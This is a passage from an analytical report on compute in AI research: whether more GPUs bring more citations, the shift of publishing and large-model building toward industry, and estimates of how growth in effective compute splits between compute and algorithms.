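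This assumes that it can hire equally good people at the same price. If they are so scarce that another $100 million attracts only 10 per cent more of them, hiring adds 1.4 points and compute becomes the better purchase. A university group that can take on another doctoral student at the usual stipend is closer to the first case. A frontier laboratory bidding against rivals for a few experienced researchers may be closer to the second. It could put most of its new money into chips and still be right to complain that it can't find enough good people.

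## Do researchers with more compute produce more influential work?

Papers whose authors report more powerful hardware attract somewhat more citations than similar papers, but hardware explains very little of why some papers succeed more than others. Since deep learning took off in 2012, technology companies and top universities have become more prominent at the main AI conferences, and the academic share of the most compute-intensive models has fallen sharply. Compute is a plausible cause of both changes, though publication records can't cleanly separate its effect from those of money, talent and choice of topic.

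### Hardware and citations in language research

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to find the GPUs reported in each paper, and checked its results against 400 papers they had labelled by hand. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both the type and number of GPUs right, on a measure that penalises both missed and false entries.

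For each paper they took the largest set of GPUs it mentions and multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed. Only 39 per cent of papers gave both the type and the number. Among those, the median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four A100s. That is a 14-fold increase. Over five years, frontier training compute growing fivefold annually would have risen about 3,000-fold. (Chip speed and training compute are different measures, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.)

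Hardware capacity was much more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the reported capacity, but only 27 to 32 per cent of citations and 20 to 33 per cent of awards.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers from the same conference and year, adjusting for topic, number of authors and number of organisations. For citations they used 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, because newer ones had had little time to collect any. These are the differences associated with ten times as much hardware:

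| Measure of influence | Difference |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic in the same year | 3.5 percentile points higher |
| Citation rank in the wider field, as classified by the database OpenAlex | 1.3 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Citations, on a logarithmic scale | 19% higher |
| Average number of citations | 61% higher |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | 3.8 percentage points higher |
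| Chance of an award | 0.9 percentage points higher (just short of significance) |

By the first measure, a paper in the middle of its group would move from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and the 54th. With hardware included, the statistical model explained only 0.4 percentage points more of the variation, so knowing how many GPUs a team had barely helps to predict how its paper will do.

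The 61 per cent figure looks much more impressive because a few very highly cited papers can raise an average a lot. Papers in the top fifth for hardware were 1.5 times as likely as the rest to be among the most-cited fifth, but 2.1 times as likely to be among the most-cited twentieth. Compute may therefore matter most for very highly cited papers. The estimated effect on awards is also larger than it looks. Only 2 per cent of papers won one, so an extra 0.9 percentage points would raise the chance by about 40 per cent, although the data are also consistent with no effect.

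Citations are less concentrated than hardware, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 80 papers use 4 GPUs each and 20 papers use 64 each, so that the 20 have 80 per cent of the GPUs. Suppose also that hardware alone determines citations, and that ten times as many GPUs always bring 61 per cent more citations. Each of the 20 papers would then get 1.8 times as many citations as each of the others, and together they would have 31 per cent of the total, which is within the range Chen and colleagues found. The difference in concentration therefore shows that returns to hardware diminish, but not how much hardware matters.

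Their measure also leaves out running time. A team that uses eight A100s for 90 days does 720 times as much computation as a team that uses eight for three hours, but their papers get the same score. By comparison, the threshold for the top 5 per cent of papers by hardware was only about ten times the median. If running time is unrelated to the amount of hardware, leaving it out makes the estimated effect of compute smaller than the real one. Chen and colleagues looked for a way to correct this, but only 92 of the 240 papers they checked by hand contained any information about running time, number of runs or similar quantities.

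Very large projects are also scarce in these data. Even in 2025, only 12 per cent of papers that gave a number of GPUs reported nine or more. The study mostly compares researchers who have one or two GPUs with researchers who have eight, so it can't show what a company gains from tens of thousands.

### A second study with a different emphasis

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers on foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. They found 5,889 such papers among 34,828 accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They report that more compute is correlated with more citations. They describe the correlation as modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for total processing speed.

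Chen and colleagues also found positive associations, so the two studies' results are closer than their summaries suggest. The studies differ mainly in what they adjust for. Hao and colleagues present simple correlations, and their sample includes general machine learning conferences, where papers on foundation models get more citations than at language conferences. If papers at the general conferences also use more hardware, pooling the two kinds of conference would produce a correlation even if compute had no effect on citations at either.

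The age of the papers could push the correlation the other way, hiding part of any real advantage. Recent papers tend to report faster chips but have had less time to collect citations. Most of the sample dates from 2024, and Hao and colleagues counted citations in March 2025, when some papers had been out for only three months. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing papers from the same year and conference.

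Hao and colleagues also had poorer data on hardware. Only about a sixth of the papers they studied gave the number of GPUs. In a survey covering 312 papers, authors could supply the number for 288, but human readers found one in only 172 of the papers and the software in only 116. Where both figures were available, 46 per cent of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated and 15 per cent reported using fewer. Some authors explained that they hadn't counted experiments left out of the final version. Published figures therefore tend to understate what a project needed, and failed projects don't appear at all.

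Hao, Huang and colleagues have much weaker evidence for their claim about acceptance than for their claim about citations. *Chasing Compute*, a web page about their study, lists paper acceptance among the things that rise with compute, and the paper's introduction extends this to all eight conferences. But only one of the eight, ICLR, publishes the papers it rejects. Rejected ICLR papers used less hardware on average than accepted ones, but Hao and colleagues describe the two distributions as "very similar". They had also removed 123 rejected papers that later appeared at other conferences in the sample. Those were probably among the better rejected papers, and if they also used more compute than the other rejected papers, removing them widened the gap.

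### Who publishes at the main conferences

If compute helps researchers to publish, organisations that could afford it should have benefited as it became more important. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tested this on 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a shock, because few people had expected a neural network trained on GPUs to do so well.

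They needed to estimate what would have happened at ten AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. For this they used generalised synthetic control, a method that looks for patterns over time that the AI conferences shared before 2012 with 47 others, on subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing. The method projects those patterns forward, and the gap between the projection and the real number of papers is the estimated effect. The table gives the average gap, in papers per conference per year:

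| Group | Counting every paper with an author from the group | Sharing credit among authors |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

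*Not statistically significant.

The second column matters because much of the growth came from joint papers, which the first column counts in full for both partners. Companies published about 41 more papers with universities per conference each year, but only 8 more on their own. Most of the extra joint papers involved a top-50 university. When Ahmed and Wahed divided credit for joint papers between the partners, every group of universities below the top 50 had fewer papers than projected. A university could fall short of the projection and still publish more than it did before 2012.

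The method passed sensible checks. Its projections for large technology companies closely matched the real numbers before 2012, and it detected no effect at software engineering conferences or for an imaginary shock in 2009. Deep learning therefore very probably changed who publishes.

It is less clear that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made trained researchers and large private datasets more valuable, and companies had advantages in both. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. A department that lost its best deep learning researcher would publish less even if it had plenty of GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed's text analysis found that large technology companies publish more on deep learning than universities do, which is as consistent with an advantage in talent as with an advantage in compute.

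Ahmed and Wahed's data end in 2019. In Hao and colleagues' newer sample, which includes some rejected papers, 74 per cent of papers had a senior author at a university and 22 per cent had one at a company. Google and Microsoft each contributed more papers than any university. These shares don't show whether the trend has continued, because Hao and colleagues counted only the senior author's employer, while Ahmed and Wahed counted every author's. They do show that companies have not taken over academic publishing, even on the subject where one would most expect it.

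### Who builds the largest models

Companies have nearly taken over the building of large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) draws on a database of about 650 notable models and examines the quarter that used the most training compute for their time. Academic groups built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s but about 10 per cent by the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams built about 81 per cent. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry groups built 16 alone and academic groups built one alone.

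Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified as notable only because many people used them. A company can get its model widely used by putting it in a popular product, so including these models could have exaggerated the change. The fall from 65 to 10 per cent is also too large to depend much on borderline cases.

Academics moved towards other subjects at the same time. Besiroglu and colleagues counted compute-related words in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers on 25 machine learning topics from 2012 to 2021. A 10 per cent rise in these words was associated with a 1.7 per cent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language processing, the fall was 2.4 per cent. The word list is crude, since it includes "size", "months" and "engineering" as well as "GPU", but Besiroglu and colleagues say that reasonable changes to it don't alter the general result.

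Many academics now study models that companies have built. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In Hao and colleagues' data for 2022 to 2024, researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, and only 13 per cent of papers were mainly about pre-training.

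The studies seem to disagree about how much better equipped industry is. Besiroglu and colleagues report that teams with an industry author at NeurIPS in 2021 used hardware five times as powerful as other teams, although they give the sample size as 2,333 papers in one place and 519 in another. Chen and colleagues find that papers with an industry author had 85 per cent more capacity, after adjusting for year, conference and topic. Hao and colleagues find no significant difference, most likely again because they looked only at the senior author. If a professor supervises a student who runs the experiments on Google's machines during an internship, Hao and colleagues count the paper as academic, while the other two studies count it as involving industry.

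### Why compute may not be the cause

Well-funded groups have more GPUs, but they also attract better students, have more famous members and can hire engineers. Any of these could bring citations. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled for the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience, the visibility of their institutions and their pattern of collaboration. In the 2,077 papers with complete data, the effect of ten times the hardware fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points. Reputation, as far as these variables measure it, explains only about an eighth of the association. The variables don't measure the ability of talented students who have not yet published.

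Researchers can also give a project more compute because it is already going well. Suppose a group tries ten ideas on two GPUs each, then gives the one that works 32 GPUs for a full set of experiments. The resulting paper will have used more compute than most and will probably be more influential, but it might have been nearly as influential with eight GPUs. A correlation between compute and influence can therefore overstate the effect of compute, even among papers by the same authors.

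Other biases make compute look less useful than it is. All the papers in the main citation analysis had passed peer review. If reviewers accept papers that have either a clever idea or impressive experiments, accepted papers with small experiments will tend to have the cleverer ideas. Comparing them with papers that have larger experiments then understates what compute contributed. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on Findings papers, which the same conferences accept but leave out of the main programme. The estimate was 4.6 points, not significantly different from 3.5, but these papers had passed review too.

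Adjusting for topic creates a similar problem. Compute may help researchers mainly by letting them switch topics, for example from grammar to language model agents, where papers use more hardware and might attract more attention. Comparing papers within each topic leaves out that benefit. Given how far academics have moved away from compute-intensive subjects, the omitted benefit could be larger than the effect Chen and colleagues measured.

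A team's own GPUs also supply only part of the compute behind its paper. Researchers who adapt a downloaded model rely on the compute its developer used to train it, and those who query a company's model online may report no GPUs. A team's hardware could therefore be only weakly linked to its citations even if total compute is strongly linked to the field's progress.

Citations are a poor measure of progress in AI capabilities. A widely used benchmark can collect thousands of citations without making any model better, and a training method that halves a company's compute use may never be published. Researchers also cite what they can use, and more of them can use a method that runs on one GPU than one that needs a thousand.

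### What a better test would look like

A compute grant could provide a much better test. If reviewers score applications and fund everyone above a cutoff, analysts can compare applicants just above it with those just below, who should be about equally good. A lottery among qualified applicants would be better still. The US National AI Research Resource could support either kind of study if it kept records of both rejected and accepted applicants.

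According to research that Ahmed and Wahed cite, Bitnet, an early computer network, helped researchers at mid-tier universities more than those at elite ones because it made collaboration easier. This suggests that shared infrastructure can narrow the gap between institutions. But Bitnet helped researchers work together and did not give them more computing power, so it is weak evidence of what free GPU time would do.

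A trial that relied on citations would also have to be large. When papers are ranked within their group, the ranks have a standard deviation of about 29 percentile points. If a lottery gave half the projects ten times as much hardware, and the true effect was the 3.5 points that Chen and colleagues estimate, analysts would need about 1,000 papers in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A smaller trial could measure the research more directly, for example by checking whether the winners ran experiments they had previously given up on, or whether their methods still worked when other groups tried them on larger models.

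## How much of the gain in model performance comes from compute and how much from algorithms?

By most estimates, growth in training compute accounts for 30% to 60% of the recent growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), and better methods and data account for the rest. Each estimate is uncertain enough that the true share could lie outside this range. The division is also partly a matter of convention, because some of the most valuable methods help far more when developers use a lot of compute, and that part of the gain comes from compute and algorithms together.

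### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure gains from algorithms is to compare how much compute developers needed to reach the same performance in different years. If one developer needed 100 units of compute in 2022 and another needed 25 a year later, methods became four times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that by 2019 the most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its 2012 performance, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

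Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated contribution of algorithms depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison. If the level is easy to reach, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so new methods seem unimportant. If the level is hard, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it at all, so almost all of the gain is attributed to new methods.

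Another approach uses many models at once and fits their performance to both compute and date:

performance = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much performance rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods, which improves over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same performance with exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies this idea to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. It replaces the parameter and training-token counts with "effective" counts, which grow exponentially with the year of publication. Fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

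Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance by benchmark scores instead of loss. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone.

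The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the estimate of k comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 and say they are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, though they found no good reason to exclude it.

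The highest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. For each of several capability levels, MIRI found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how quickly the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels MIRI trusted most was about 60-fold a year.

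### From rates to shares

Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. Because effective compute is a product, logarithms turn it into a sum that we can divide between the two causes. If algorithms improve a-fold a year, compute's share is:

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln a)

| Estimate | Gain from algorithms each year | Growth in effective compute each year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
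| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 80-fold | 37% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 300-fold | 28% |

The estimates in the second row add up to roughly the observed improvement in the most capable models, which was 0.55 points of capability a year. With k at 0.168, fivefold annual growth in compute should add 0.27 points a year, and better methods add 0.30, for a total of 0.57.

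The uncertainty within each row is about as large as the differences between rows. The 95 per cent interval for the threefold estimate, recalculated with newer data, is 1.5 to 64, which means compute's share could be anywhere from 80 to 28 per cent. Ho and colleagues report a range of 1 to 50, which corresponds to a share of 100 to 29 per cent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the threefold estimate, puts the current rate at about 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Compute's share would then be 41 per cent, with a range of 70 to 29.

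### Why the estimates differ

The threefold rate covers only pre-training, and its data end in 2023. The sixfold rate covers newer models and includes some of the benefit of later stages of training, so both rates could be correct.

MIRI's rates describe catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Matching a capability is often easier than reaching a new one. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the 3 per cent excludes the compute Google used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match a known capability, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone build the first model that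 has it.

For this reason, the bottom two rows of the table don't really belong in a calculation about the frontier. They combine compute growth in the largest models with efficiency gains in the smaller models that follow them. They would be a fair guide only if frontier developers improved their methods as quickly as their followers catch up, and MIRI itself distinguishes between these two kinds of progress.

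Some of MIRI's individual results are also implausible. At one capability level, the compute needed seems to have fallen 30,000-fold a year. The first model at that level was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later using far less compute, according to MIRI's data. The drop reflects how much compute xAI used for the performance it got, rather than a week of progress. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the results. Removing them lowered the average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median looks fairly robust.

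Reasoning models are a harder problem for MIRI. It scored them at the setting that lets them reason longest, but counted only their training compute. A small model that reaches an old score by reasoning for longer has partly replaced training compute with inference compute.

The estimates that use a fitted formula have a different weakness. The threefold estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, which its author now calls "clearly false". Suppose a small model enters the dataset only if it performs surprisingly well, while a large one enters because of its size. The small models will then have better methods than average, so the advantage of using more compute will look smaller than it is, and the formula will attribute too much of the gain to the passage of time. Epoch AI reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that biases of this general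 kind could mean the true rate is as much as nine times slower than estimated, though they could also make the estimate too low.

### Methods that work better at scale

These estimates don't show which inventions made models more efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by taking a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one feature at a time with an older version, and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach a fixed loss.

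The gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67-fold, and a better way of representing the order of words gave 1.44-fold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55-fold, but the four together produced only 1.33-fold.

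Even the switch to transformers brought only a modest gain at this size. Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token after another, and the most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total gain to 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

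They found a likely explanation when they trained each type of network at a range of sizes. For each they fitted this formula:

loss = 1.9 + A/C^α

C is training compute, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases. α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer with features from around 2017, and 0.093 for a modern transformer. The two transformers therefore improved with compute at nearly the same rate, and faster than the LSTM. This makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with compute.

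The published constants (A is 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the older transformer) are enough to work out how much. The table shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match that transformer:

| Compute used by the transformer (FLOP) | Compute the LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280-fold |
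| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5. The gain shrinks with less compute, and it would disappear at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP if the formula held for even smaller networks. The training run in the first row is so small that an H800 chip running at a quarter of its peak speed would finish it in 40 seconds. A researcher limited to runs of that size would see the transformer as a good idea but not a revolutionary one.

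The other scale-dependent change was Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. Before 2022, developers could follow *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. That advice was nearly right for small models and increasingly wasteful for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste from the scaling law rather than by experiment. They then extrapolated all their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

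| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokens, many small inventions or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

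### What this does to the split

Suppose developers had only trained larger transformers after 2018, without improving the design, and compute had grown fivefold a year. The formula implies that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still have grown 1.7-fold a year. Anyone measuring efficiency against the LSTM would have reported rapid algorithmic progress, even though there were no new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that much of the threefold annual rate is of this kind, because the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers yielded larger gains as compute grew.

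Whether researchers find any algorithmic progress can depend on the baseline they choose. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate an efficiency gain of about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the gain is a constant factor of two, so the annual rate is zero.

If we move the 1.7-fold gain from algorithms to compute, compute's share changes a great deal. It rises from 59 to 79 per cent on the threefold estimate, and from 47 to 63 per cent on the sixfold one. (This assumes that those estimates include the whole of the 1.7-fold gain, which nobody has checked.)

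Both ways of counting are valid, because the gain needed both transformers and the extra compute. The extra compute would have achieved much less if it had gone into LSTMs, and transformers without it would have brought a gain of about 14-fold instead of 1,300-fold. We can still ask how much of the gain would have been lost with less compute or with older methods, but the two losses will add up to more than the total gain.

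How much a developer gains from better algorithms also depends on the scale of its training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone who trained models with only 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained as little as 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, while Moore's law would have given them about 32 times as much computing power. For small developers, hardware may have improved faster than algorithms, while the largest developers gained by a factor of thousands from algorithms they could use at full scale.

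### How reliable is the 88 per cent?

Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments. The final ones took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI criticises them for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", since the tests with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate would change if LSTMs improved at a different rate above that level. Nobody can check the prediction against a real model, because nobody has trained an LSTM with the roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP it would need to match the 2023 transformer.

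Small errors in α greatly affect the estimated gain over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25 per cent in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept A fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though that test is unfairly harsh because it also changes the losses they measured. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more robust than any particular total. The first version of the paper, which extrapolated to a larger budget of about 10²³ FLOP, gave a total of over 20,000-fold.

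The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published little about large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They tried some obvious alternatives, but two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size, and a common safeguard against memorising the training data also hurt the LSTM's performance.

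A smaller problem is that Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla figure with the original constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which later turned out to be wrong. With the corrected constants, the gain from rebalancing at this scale is about 2.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold. This doesn't affect the 88 per cent, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer with a balanced budget and used the formula only to divide its advantage between rebalancing and the switch to transformers, so a smaller gain from rebalancing means a larger one from the switch.

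A more serious limitation is that they tested no changes in data. Epoch AI thinks both scale dependence and better data matter. It notes that scale-dependent methods can't easily explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew.

### Better data or better networks?

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a 2026 experiment in which Patel and Han took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models from scratch on different combinations of design and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

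At the largest compute budget, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design improved it as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The 2019 data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 data, developers searched far more of the web and trained software to select text that improves a model's performance.

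Patel and Han conclude that the gains from new data and new design are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a design effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Their yearly figures suggest more overlap. Over six years, independent gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the joint gain they report, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only 15-fold. If the new data alone gives a 12-fold gain, adding the new design increases that by only a quarter. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between changes to the network.

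If algorithmic efficiency improves 1.57-fold a year, compute's share would be 78 per cent. That is probably too high for frontier models, for reasons Patel and Han themselves give. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gains from scale-dependent methods are still small. Some newer features are also meant to keep very large training runs stable or let models handle longer texts, and do little for a small network. If Patel and Han are right that the main achievement of model research was to make large amounts of compute usable at all, counting compute savings misses most of what the researchers did.

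Data may also matter less at the frontier than it did in this experiment. A small network gains a lot from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text as well. A developer training a large network who filters too strictly may run out of new text and have to repeat what is left. The experiment also covers only the selection of existing text, not text that developers commission from experts or generate with other models.

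An example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* fits the view that no single cause dominates. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about $43,000. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a model called nanochat, which cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. The essay suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully and 8 from better data, all guesses chosen to multiply to 600. This breakdown shows that the total is easy to reach without any single large invention after the transformer, but it isn't evidence that the reduction happened this way.

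The essay also warns against counting the same gain twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their peak speed that it uses might fall from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips have to wait for one another. If its engineers then bring the share back up to 60 per cent, they might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an analyst who estimates the company's compute by assuming that it always uses 60 per cent of peak speed has already counted that gain. The essay suggests that such double counting inflates the guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

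### Private methods

The largest developers no longer publish their best methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much those methods improve performance. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then divided the differences in score into four parts: the effect of compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's lasting advantage, and factors specific to each model.

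Progress shared across developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of the period. Efficiency varied by more than that between developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text generated by other models, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to produce that text, which may explain part of Microsoft's figure. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom.

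Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute, well above the shares in the table of estimates. They also find that growth in compute is enough to explain all of the improvement in the best score.

This result depends on how they define the frontier. Their best early model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, so their early data evidently omit GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI had released in March 2023. Their best late model is GPT-4.5. They report that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, but at fivefold annual growth it would have risen only about 50-fold in two and a half years. Anyone who compares a model that was behind the frontier with one of the largest ever trained will find that most of the gain came from compute.

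Their estimate of shared progress doesn't depend on those two models, and it agrees with earlier work. A 7.5-fold gain over the 1.6 years between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last is about 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, its share of the gain is 56 per cent, close to the 59 per cent from the oldest estimate in the table.

Mertens and colleagues find that methods play a much larger role below the frontier than at it. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, with private and shared methods contributing about equally. Private methods seem to do more to improve small models than to advance the best ones.

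### Reinforcement learning

Recent progress is the hardest to divide between compute and algorithms, because so much of it comes after pre-training. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains came entirely from later training, mainly from more reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not confirmed the claim, but it would fit the evidence that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

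An analyst whose dataset records only pre-training compute would see no growth in compute over those 18 months and would attribute the whole improvement to algorithms, even though OpenAI was using more and more compute for reinforcement learning. Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model with 100 units of compute and adds 10 units of reinforcement learning, then a year later starts from the same pre-trained model and adds 100. Total compute has risen from 110 units to 200, but the dataset would record 100 for both models.

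The early gains were probably too large for that to explain all of them. A 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. This estimate leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use each time they answer. The switch did involve a new idea, but it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the idea itself and how much from the compute used to apply it.

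Nobody has published a reliable split between compute and algorithms for post-training. Epoch AI says developers disclose too little about post-training compute to establish even its growth rate, and the only annual figure it found for progress in post-training methods is Anthropic's informal guess of threefold. The benefit of reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, in which case the training's value depended on the compute already used in pre-training.

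## Can more research labour make up for limited compute?

Extra research labour, from people or AI, can replace some of the compute that experiments need, but nobody has established how much. An estimate based on the records of four AI companies gives opposite answers depending on how experiments are described. Progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Outside evaluators guess AI labour caused most of the speedup, while a critic thinks extra research compute explains much of it.

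### A formula for research output

The Cobb-Douglas formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used takes for granted how well labour can replace compute. Economists who want to leave that open use a more general one, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

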